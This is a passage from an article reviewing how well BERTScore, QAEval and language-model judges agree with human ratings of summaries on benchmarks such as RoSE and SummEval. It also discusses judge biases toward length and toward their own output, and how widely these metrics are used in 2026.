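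- On long government reports, no judge had a positive correlation with coverage, and BERTScore's was −0.46. BERTScore's limit of 512 tokens would have cut off most of each report.

The difference between RoSE and SummEval probably has several causes. RoSE rewards a summary for containing the facts in one particular reference, while SummEval's experts gave an overall grade, which is closer to what a language model does when asked to grade a summary. SummEval's ratings had also been public for longer, so they may have been in the judges' training data. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) used RoSE to test GPT-4 partly because OpenAI's models were very unlikely to have trained on RoSE's labels.

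In their 2025 review, Oliva and colleagues similarly find that language-model judges usually agree with people better than older metrics do, but that the correlations are still low to moderate and vary a lot between methods. They also note that a judge's grade can change with the wording of the instructions, and that judges may favour long, polished answers even when these contain errors, or text of a kind familiar to the model. *LLM-ReSum* shows how much the choice of model matters, since one judge had a τ of 0.76 with SummEval's coherence ratings and another only 0.37.

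A model's bias towards its own output is a particular problem when the same model writes and grades the summaries. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) reports that this bias inflates scores on SummEval and RoSE. Researchers can reduce it by using a judge from a different developer. BERTScore and QAEval avoid its most direct form because a person writes the reference, but they have other biases that can be just as large. For example, any score that measures only recall tends to be higher for longer summaries.

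The judges in these tests are much weaker than the models available in late 2026, so the results probably understate what a current judge could do. In translation, newer language models agree with human raters much better than BERTScore does. The older results still show that a judge's agreement with people has to be checked for each kind of text and rating, as with BERTScore and QAEval.

### Use of the two metrics in 2026

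BERTScore is still widely used. *References Matter* counted the metrics in summarization papers from three major language-processing conferences in 2023 and 2024. ROUGE appeared in 79% of the papers and BERTScore in 44%. When papers used a language model as a judge, they did so without references 66% of the time. In 2026, researchers still use BERTScore in new studies of summaries, translations and answers to questions.

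QAEval has a much smaller role. *References Matter* did not include it among the five metrics it selected as commonly used, and in 2026 it appears as a baseline in studies that propose something newer. Those results are weak evidence of its quality. In *LLM-ReSum*, both the exact match and the token F1 versions had correlations of exactly zero on six of the seven datasets, the same implausible result as in *LongSumEval*. A third version, apparently the share of questions for which the answering model found an answer, had a τ of 0.42 with accuracy and 0.25 with relevance on SummEval. The model therefore found answers at different rates for different systems, so the zeros probably result from how the answers were compared or what the questions were based on.

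Nguyen and colleagues don't show whether QAEval would improve if current models replaced BART and ELECTRA. QAPyramid and *LongSumEval* use newer language models, but they also change the questions, so any difference in their results could come from either change. A fair test would keep QAEval's questions and references and replace only the models that find and verify the answers.
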